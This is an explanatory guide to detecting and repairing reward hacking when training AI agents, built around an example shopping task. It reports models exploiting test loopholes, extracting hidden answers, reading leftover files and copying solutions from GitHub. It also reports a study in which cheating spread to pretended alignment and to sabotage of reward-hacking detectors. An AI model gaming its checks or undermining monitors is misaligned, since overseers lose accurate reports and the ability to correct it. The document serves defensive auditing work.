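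In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared sparse and dense rewards by training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to solve programming problems. The environment had a deliberate loophole that let an answer replace the function that ran the tests. The sparse reward gave full credit for passing every test and none otherwise, while the dense reward was proportional to the number of tests passed.

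Exploitation took over slightly later with the dense reward, but the difference was not statistically significant. At the end, the level of exploitation was almost the same, and the dense reward gave slightly more correct answers.

The models discovered the loophole at about the same time under the sparse and dense rewards, but the exploit then spread more slowly under the dense reward because the first exploits stood out less from the other answers. Suppose one answer in a group of 16 exploits the loophole and earns 3, while the other 15 fail. Under a sparse reward, the failures all earn 0 and the exploit has an advantage of +3.87. Under a dense reward, five failures might pass no tests, five a third of them and five two-thirds, for rewards of 0, 1 and 2, which lowers the exploit's advantage to +2.02. An honest solution would lose the same amount, so the effect is not specific to exploits.

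Two runs with dense rewards failed in another way, one of them in a version without the loophole. Their answers grew longer until all of them reached the length limit. Wong and colleagues think these useless answers scored better than partly correct ones in some groups. They did not find this failure with the ordinary sparse reward.

The comparison is weak evidence that dense rewards are safe. Without countermeasures, every run with the sparse reward ended in widespread exploitation, so the dense reward could hardly have done worse. More importantly, the loophole was in the tests, which both rewards relied on. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a reward with an existing flaw is made denser, but it does not test Yang and colleagues' claim that a separate shaping term can introduce a new one.

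A bonus for forward steps led an agent to walk in circles, and the prediction reward in Wang's experiments led agents to stand still. In both cases, the added term rewarded something the agent could do without attempting the task. Whether an agent can collect intermediate rewards while failing the task seems to matter more than how many rewards there are.

No web experiment has settled how often agents exploit shaped rewards. The web studies in earlier sections mainly compare success rates with and without shaping, but an agent could exploit the progress markers in many failed rollouts and still succeed more often overall. A proper test would train the same agent on the same sites with each type of reward, use a reliable success check, count the failed rollouts that earned a high reward, and record how they earned it. It could also show whether setting the final potential to zero reduces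 exploitation in practice, and whether larger web agents find more loopholes.

### Cheating in current systems

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found cheating when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR defined cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task did not allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

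| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The three estimates come from the same runs, but the highest is more than 20 times the lowest. Excluding the cheating did not solve the problem, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that the estimate depended on. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measure of the model's ability.

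METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. This is consistent with what Pan and colleagues found, but one model does not establish a trend, and METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. Reward hacking may also have had effects outside test environments. Wong and colleagues mention it as a suggested explanation for a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, working on a cybersecurity benchmark, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

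Other systems show much less exploitation. An audit of 4,352 *Occamy-1.0* rollouts confirmed four cases of hacking, or about 0.1%, all from repeated attempts at one task. The developers had already isolated the agents' workspaces and restricted their tools. Exploitation can still be a serious problem for training when the average rate is low, because an exploit that works on one task may spread to every rollout of that task.

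The exploit rate also depends on what a team counts. *Incident-Arena* separates attempts, such as looking for solution files, from deliberate strategies to pass the checks, and counts an exploit as successful only if it also earns the reward. Unsuccessful attempts do not reinforce the behaviour, but they show where the agent is looking for exploits.

### From reward hacking to wider misbehaviour

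An agent that learns to exploit its reward may also begin to misbehave in ways it was never rewarded for. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) reports this effect. The researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its instructions or through further training on synthetic documents. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding environments where those methods could work.

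At about the same time as the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in unrelated tests. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims and pretended to share its developers' goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken that code in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but much of the misbehaviour remained in agentic tasks. That limitation matters for web agents because their work consists of acting on web pages.

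Preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training and inoculation prompting all helped. Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that exploiting the task is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but its misbehaviour spreads much less beyond the task. This is probably because a model that cheats against its instructions also learns to act in untrustworthy ways generally, while a model that has permission to cheat does not.

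In September 2026, *Shallow Beliefs* independently reproduced the main result in a simple, publicly available environment, with four or five training runs per condition. Reward hacking increased misbehaviour in other tests. Inoculation prompting and training in an environment without the loophole each reduced this effect.

The study also tested whether invented documents could replace the prompt by changing the model's beliefs about reward hacking. Tests suggested that the model had accepted the new beliefs, yet the misbehaviour still spread. The documents also made the model behave somewhat worse before reinforcement learning began, mainly in a test of whether it would disrupt monitoring. Similar documents influenced what the model learned when the aim was to teach it a new association rather than replace an existing one.

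Researchers still disagree about whether such measures remove the misbehaviour or only make it harder to find. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide it, so that it appears only in certain contexts. A model might then pass ordinary tests but misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data.

The experiments involved deliberate cheating on programming tasks. They do not show that a web agent that learns to stop at the checkout would become deceptive elsewhere, since that agent breaks no instruction and conceals nothing. An agent that learns to report purchases it never made, or to read the answer from a hidden file, is closer to the cheating that spread to other behavior in the experiments. Inoculation prompting would not make either agent useful, because both would still learn the exploit instead of buying what the customer asked for.

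## Auditing the reward before and during training

An audit of the reward has to start before training and continue until training ends, because a reviewer can find some faults by reading the code, but others appear only once an agent tries to maximise the reward. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training a language model in 147 environments for software, science, finance and other work. The team audited the environments beforehand but still merged another 305 fixes during the run, and they discovered many types of fault from the agents' rollouts rather than from the code. When Epoch AI, a research organisation, interviewed people about such environments, they consistently named resistance to reward hacking as a key sign of quality.

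### The reward log

Each reward or penalty gets its own line in the log, with the step, the rule and its version, the evidence from the shop's records, and the amount. In this example, the agent makes three errors in a row and then buys the right kettle.

| Step | Rule and version | Evidence in the shop's records | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Error burst, version 2 | The shop refused three requests, at steps 5 to 7, to add a kettle without a colour | −0.05 |
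| 12 | Right kettle, version 3 | The cart holds one of product 118 (1.7 litres), so Φ rises from 0 to 0.4 | +0.10 |
| 16 | Home address, version 3 | The checkout address matches the home address in the saved copy, so Φ rises to 0.7 | +0.075 |
| 20 | Correct order, version 3 | Order 5521 is the only new order, for one of product 118 to the home address, so Φ rises to 1 | +0.075 |
| End | Success check, version 5 | All five conditions hold | +1 |

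The amounts add up to 1.20, and a reviewer can recompute them without rerunning the shop. The team will change its rules during training, so without the version numbers, two identical rollouts from different weeks could have different totals and nobody could tell why.

When the success check returns 0, the log should also record which condition failed. It helps to store every record that changed, including fields that no current rule uses, because a later version of a rule may need them. Zhang and colleagues' simulator similarly makes every accepted change traceable.

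A log with a separate line for each reward term also shows when one mistake is penalized twice. *HERALD* (2026) audits a reward for search agents that cite their sources. The reward subtracts 0.55 times the average of seven warning flags, so a single flag lowers it by 0.55/7, or about 0.08. The audit also tests an extra penalty of 1.2 for one of those flags, which raises that flag's total penalty to about 1.28. A designer may want the double penalty, but should know it exists. In the test shop, a blocked order could similarly count both as a violation and as one of the three errors in a burst.

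Recording the step number of each reward saves reviewers a lot of reading. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) collected 169 rollouts in which research agents cheat, 128 of them with cheating that the researchers inserted. The median rollout has 264 commands, and the median number of cheating commands is one. That command may come long before the reward, so the team also needs to keep the full record of pages and requests. For example, an agent that opens a leftover file at step 3 gets no reward until it adds the kettle named in that file to its cart.

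It also needs to record what the checking program read. *BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 agent runs and found that the ordinary records were almost never enough to establish whether an attempted exploit had affected the reward.

### Probe runs with known totals

A probe run is a scripted rollout whose correct total the team works out in advance. The full kettle reward combines the parts from earlier sections:

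R = S + 0.25 × Φ(final state) − 0.05 × B

B is the number of error bursts, capped at 3. A forbidden order ends the rollout and sets R to −0.20, whatever happened before.

| Probe run | S | Final Φ | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the right kettle without a burst | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Buys it after one burst | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.20 |
| Adds and removes the right kettle repeatedly, then leaves it in the cart | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.10 |
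| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Has three bursts and makes no progress | 0 | 0 | 3 | −0.15 |
| Places a forbidden order | 0 | Any | Any | −0.20 |

The outcomes rank the way the team wants. Even a purchase after three bursts earns 1.10, while the highest-scoring failure, a correct order plus an unwanted newsletter subscription, earns 0.25. Leaving the kettle in the cart earns slightly more than doing nothing.

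If the reward program ranks two probes in the wrong order, a reviewer recomputes both totals by hand from the written rules. If the program's totals match the hand-computed ones, the rules are wrong. If they differ, the code does not follow the rules, and the size of the difference often identifies the bug.

| Probe run | Correct total | Faulty total | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the right kettle 15 times and removes it 14 times | 0.10 | 1.50 | The program pays for rises in Φ but does not deduct for falls |
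| Does nothing | 0 | 1 | The success check looks for bad orders, finds no orders at all and passes the rollout |
| Orders the right kettle with a descaling kit | −0.20 | 0.175 | The rule against forbidden orders did not apply, so the agent kept its progress reward |
| Places a forbidden order after three bursts | −0.20 | −0.35 | The program subtracts the bursts from the fixed total |
| Buys the right kettle without a burst | 1.25 | 1.075 | The cart and address markers lapse when the shop empties the cart, which leaves Φ at 0.3 |

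The last fault would be easy to miss, because a purchase at 1.075 still ranks above every failure. The team should compare the exact rewards as well as their order.

Probe runs can't expose every incentive, because they compare single rollouts, whereas training optimizes average reward. Even though all six totals in the first table are correct, an agent that rarely buys the right kettle can still earn more on average by always stopping at checkout. The team has to calculate the average rewards for such cases separately.

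### Choosing harder probes

Doing nothing is one of several trivial strategies worth testing. Zarov and colleagues fixed 16 environments in which a constant answer, or something equally simple, earned much of the available score. One task was to build an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. An interpreter that printed "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 rollouts ended at exactly that score. The researchers now recommend testing automatically that empty, constant and do-nothing answers score about zero. For the kettle task, trivial strategies to test include claiming that every kettle has sold out and ordering the first product on the page.

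Besides the scripted cheats described earlier, Hu and colleagues test whether each component of the reward measures what it is meant to. They start from a correct result, damage whatever one component measures, and require that component's score to fall. In the test shop, a script could change the delivery address on a completed order to the office. If the success check still returns 1, it isn't reading the address from the order.

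They also reject a task unless two independently written solvers produce identical results. In the kettle task, this check could expose the ambiguity in "cheapest" if one solver counted the delivery charge and the other did not.

Scripts test only the exploits that someone has thought of. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on Xiaomi's models, describes using an agent to look for others. The developers gave the agent examples of past exploits on programming tasks and let it attack each environment. It found many exploits that they had not encountered in training. They repaired the environments and reran the agent, which repeatedly found more weaknesses, until it could no longer exploit any of the environments. Such weaknesses are also common in published tasks. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that three leading models, when told to cheat,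 succeeded on 22% of 1,860 terminal tasks.

The kettle team could likewise ask a capable agent to earn the reward on an isolated copy of the shop without buying the right kettle. Each exploit it finds would become a permanent probe run. Finding no exploits is weaker evidence, because the agent in training may make far more attempts and will change as it learns. The MiMo developers still detected some exploitation during training.

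All the probes should run again after any change to the reward code or the shop, because a redesigned checkout can break a marker even if the reward code stays the same.

### Plotting each component separately

During training, the average total reward can rise while the agent gets worse at the task. These invented figures are averages over 1,000 kettle rollouts at two points in a run.

| Component | After 100 updates | After 200 updates |
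|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Progress | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Error bursts | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Forbidden orders | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The total reward has nearly doubled, but the agent now buys the right kettle in 6% of attempts instead of 10%. It makes fewer errors, places fewer forbidden orders and gets further through the task, as the team would expect if the agent were learning to stop at checkout. The fall in success is more than three times its standard error with 1,000 rollouts at each point, but could easily be chance with 100, so the team needs a reasonably large sample before it reacts.

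The averages do not show how strongly each component affects the update, because normalisation can magnify a small component. The variance terms from the section on group-relative training therefore belong on the same dashboard.

### A second success check

If the success check has a flaw, the success curve will rise as the agent learns to exploit that flaw. A second check that never contributes to the reward can reveal this. Someone who did not write the first check should write the second from the task instruction, using different evidence where possible.

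For the kettle task, the second check could run after the shop's overnight processing and look for a parcel containing the right kettle and addressed to the home. This would catch the order paid for with an expired card, which passes all five original conditions. Running such a slow check on every rollout would hold up training, but it only has to cover a sample.

Suppose the original check passes 400 of 1,000 rollouts and the second passes 390. Later in training, the original passes 550 and the second passes 380. Almost all of the apparent improvement is suspect. The team should also compare the two checks' verdicts rollout by rollout, because false passes and false failures can offset each other and leave the pass rates similar.

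The MiMo developers make this kind of comparison before training. A coding agent attempts each task four times. A second agent reads the instruction, the tests, a reference solution and the four logs, states what a correct solution requires, and judges each attempt. If it rejects an attempt that passed the tests, the tests may be too loose. If it accepts an attempt that failed, the tests may be too strict, or the program may have crashed. The second agent can also be wrong, so a disagreement is only a reason to review the task.

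The second check loses its value if the team uses it to choose which version of the agent to keep. Doing so selects for agents that pass both checks, including any that exploit a flaw the checks share. After using a check for several such choices, the team should write a new one.

Neither check would catch an agent that reads the expected product from a leftover file, because the order is correct. The team can test for this on copies of the shop with new products and prices, where the old file names the wrong kettle. If success drops sharply on those copies, the agent was probably relying on the file. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants exploits whose use a program can detect with certainty. In the test shop, such an exploit could be a decoy file naming an expensive kettle that no careful shopper would choose. The decoy should appear only in evaluation copies, so that the agent doesn't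 practise using it.

### Which rollouts to read

The team can't read every rollout, so it needs to pick those most likely to reveal a fault. The first to read are failures with high progress, which in the kettle task are rollouts that end at Φ = 0.7 or 1 without success. Rollouts on which the two checks disagree are also worth reading, as are the highest-scoring rollouts and a small random sample.

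Clusters of rollouts with the same total are also worth checking. A peak at 0.175 suggests agents that stop at checkout, and a peak at 0.25 suggests correct orders accompanied by an unwanted change. A total of 0.10 could come from a kettle left in the cart or from a correct order with a newsletter subscription after three bursts (0.25 − 0.15), and reading the log distinguishes the two.

Zarov and colleagues ran audits every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. Programs searched the logs for suspicious actions, such as reading the grader's files, and for clusters of sessions with exactly the same score. For the three best sessions in each environment, the team reconstructed the submitted work from the log and checked what it did. They confirmed every finding in the raw logs before changing anything.

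Reviewers should judge what the agent did, because how much of their reasoning is visible differs between models. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, counts an exploit attempt only if the commands themselves show its purpose. Language models read every run, and people checked each case before it counted. The published data list 11 borderline cases separately, so readers can apply a different standard.

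A suspicion score can help decide which rollouts people read first. *Incident-Arena* has a model score each rollout from 0 to 1, with 0.3 as the threshold for an attempt and 0.85 for a deliberate exploit. *Occamy-1.0* starts with fixed rules, which take little compute, and updates them after each new confirmed case.

Groups in which every attempt fails should also be checked, because the agent may not be at fault. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using model judges to investigate whether such a task is hard, has unclear requirements, runs in a broken environment or has a faulty grader. The developers also look for nearly identical submissions that received different grades.

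Recording a technical fault as a task failure can train the agent to avoid useful behaviour. Suppose the test shop often times out after an agent has opened many product pages, and each timeout counts as a reward of 0. Training will then discourage the agent from comparing kettles. Zarov and colleagues warn that such false zeros bias learning because they depend on the agent's behaviour. The program should rerun or discard these rollouts.

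### Warning signs and conditions for stopping

| Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Total reward rises while success stays flat or falls | The agent earns more from progress than from attempting the purchase |
| The original check passes more rollouts, but the second check does not | The agent is exploiting a flaw in the original check |
| Many rollouts have exactly the same total | The agent has found a simple strategy that earns a fixed amount |
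| Failed rollouts get shorter and contain fewer errors | Penalties are so high that giving up pays |
| Burst penalties fall, but the number of errors does not | The agent spaces out its errors |
| The same final records earn different totals | A model judge is inconsistent, or rollouts share a database |
| A task that a script used to complete now always fails | A change to the site or the checking program has broken it |
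| Success on one task jumps suddenly | The answer has leaked, or the agent has discovered a loophole |

Any of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A capable agent will also produce many rollouts that score exactly 1.25, and success can jump when an agent first learns to use a filter. The team can use the signs to choose which logs to read.

It is easier to stop a run if the team has agreed on the conditions beforehand. Reasonable ones for the kettle task would be:

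- Stop at once if the agent reaches the checking program, the saved database or anything outside the test shop.
- Stop at once if a probe run no longer gives its expected total.
- Pause if the original check's pass rate exceeds the second check's by more than 5 percentage points over 1,000 rollouts.
- Pause if success falls at two evaluations in a row while the total reward rises.
- Pause training on a task if reviewers confirm the same exploit in two of its rollouts.

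The numbers are judgement calls, and the last one is strict because exploits can spread quickly within a task.

### Repairing the rule

When reviewers find an exploit, they should first reproduce it with a script, which confirms that the exploit works and provides a test for the repair. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) does this for programming benchmarks. It confirms exploits by running them and supplies each fix as a test, which it has also run.

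A repair should remove what makes the exploit possible, because blocking one route often leads the agent to find another. In one set of programming tasks, agents had copied solutions from the project's version history. After Zarov and colleagues removed that history, 24 of 66 sessions in one audit fetched the code or the fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others.

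In another task, where agents had to write a compiler, one agent stored the expected outputs for the public test programs in a table. The environment already renamed variables to prevent this, but the table ignored names and still matched all 518 altered programs. Deeper changes to the code made the table fail on 98.6% of them, and the researchers regard newly generated test programs as the only complete fix. The equivalent in the test shop would be to create new products and prices for each group of rollouts and store the expected answer on a machine the agent cannot reach, since deleting one leftover file would not protect against the next one.

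A stricter rule can also reject legitimate solutions. Zarov and colleagues had to fix 23 environments in which their safeguards blocked such solutions or a valid result never reached the agent. The kettle team can check for this by applying its new rule to stored rollouts. Suppose the rule now also requires an accepted payment, and it rejects 150 of 2,000 earlier successes. The team reads those 150 and finds that 140 used the expired card, but 10 paid with a gift voucher that the rule did not recognise. The team should correct the rule and rescore the rollouts before resuming training.

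### Dealing with rewarded exploits

Rescoring shows how many exploits earned a reward, but the team still has to decide what to do with them in training. The MiMo developers set the reward of a confirmed exploit to 0 and then recalculate the group's advantages. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes leaving confirmed exploits out of training. A group of 8 under a terminal reward, with one honest purchase, one purchase based on a leftover file and six failures, illustrates the difference.

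| Treatment | Advantage of honest purchase | Advantage of exploit | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the reward unchanged | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Set the exploit's reward to 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Remove the exploit from the group | +2.45 | None | −0.41 |

Setting a flagged rollout's reward to 0 discourages the exploit, but it discourages honest behaviour if the detector is wrong. Mistakenly removing the rollout from training wastes a good rollout but does no other harm, so removal is safer when reviewers are unsure. Training against a detector can also teach the agent to hide an exploit instead of abandoning it.

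In the MiMo runs, confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of rollouts. Each update used about 25,000 rollouts, so there could still be up to 500 confirmed exploits per update, plus any that the grader missed. The developers also compared training with and without the grader that resets these rewards, but they reported success rates and rollout lengths, not exploit rates. It is therefore unclear how much the grader reduced exploitation.

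### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

Correcting the scores doesn't undo what the model has already learned from them. The team may need to return to a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved earlier in training), so it has to know when the exploit began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an auditing agent that dated the start of an exploit in three cases. The agent sampled outputs from across the run, identified a suspicious pattern, found two checkpoints between which the pattern became common, and then narrowed that interval. In a fourth case, it compared only the first and last checkpoints, which can reveal an exploit but not when it began. The patterns in the three successful cases were all visible in the text, and subtler exploits may be harder to date.

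For example, the kettle agent might open the leftover file in 0% of its rollouts after 200 updates and 40% after 400. The team checks update 300 and finds 2%, then update 250 and finds 0%. The exploit probably began between updates 250 and 300, and the checkpoint at 250 is the latest one checked that looks clean.

Returning to the checkpoint from update 250 discards 150 updates if the run has reached 400, so the team should first test whether that is necessary. It can run the current agent and the checkpoint on the same tasks in the repaired shop. If the current agent succeeds more often and no longer looks for the file, training can continue from there. If it still looks for the file or has stopped comparing kettles, going back probably takes less training than correcting it. None of the interventions Wang tested restored a collapsed agent, so repairing the reward alone may not be enough.

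Deliberate cheating is a stronger reason to go back to an earlier checkpoint, even if success recovers. In the Anthropic experiments described earlier, models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests, and a purchase check would not detect that misbehavior. Before resuming from either checkpoint, the team should rerun every probe, including the new exploit, and confirm that each total matches its expected value.
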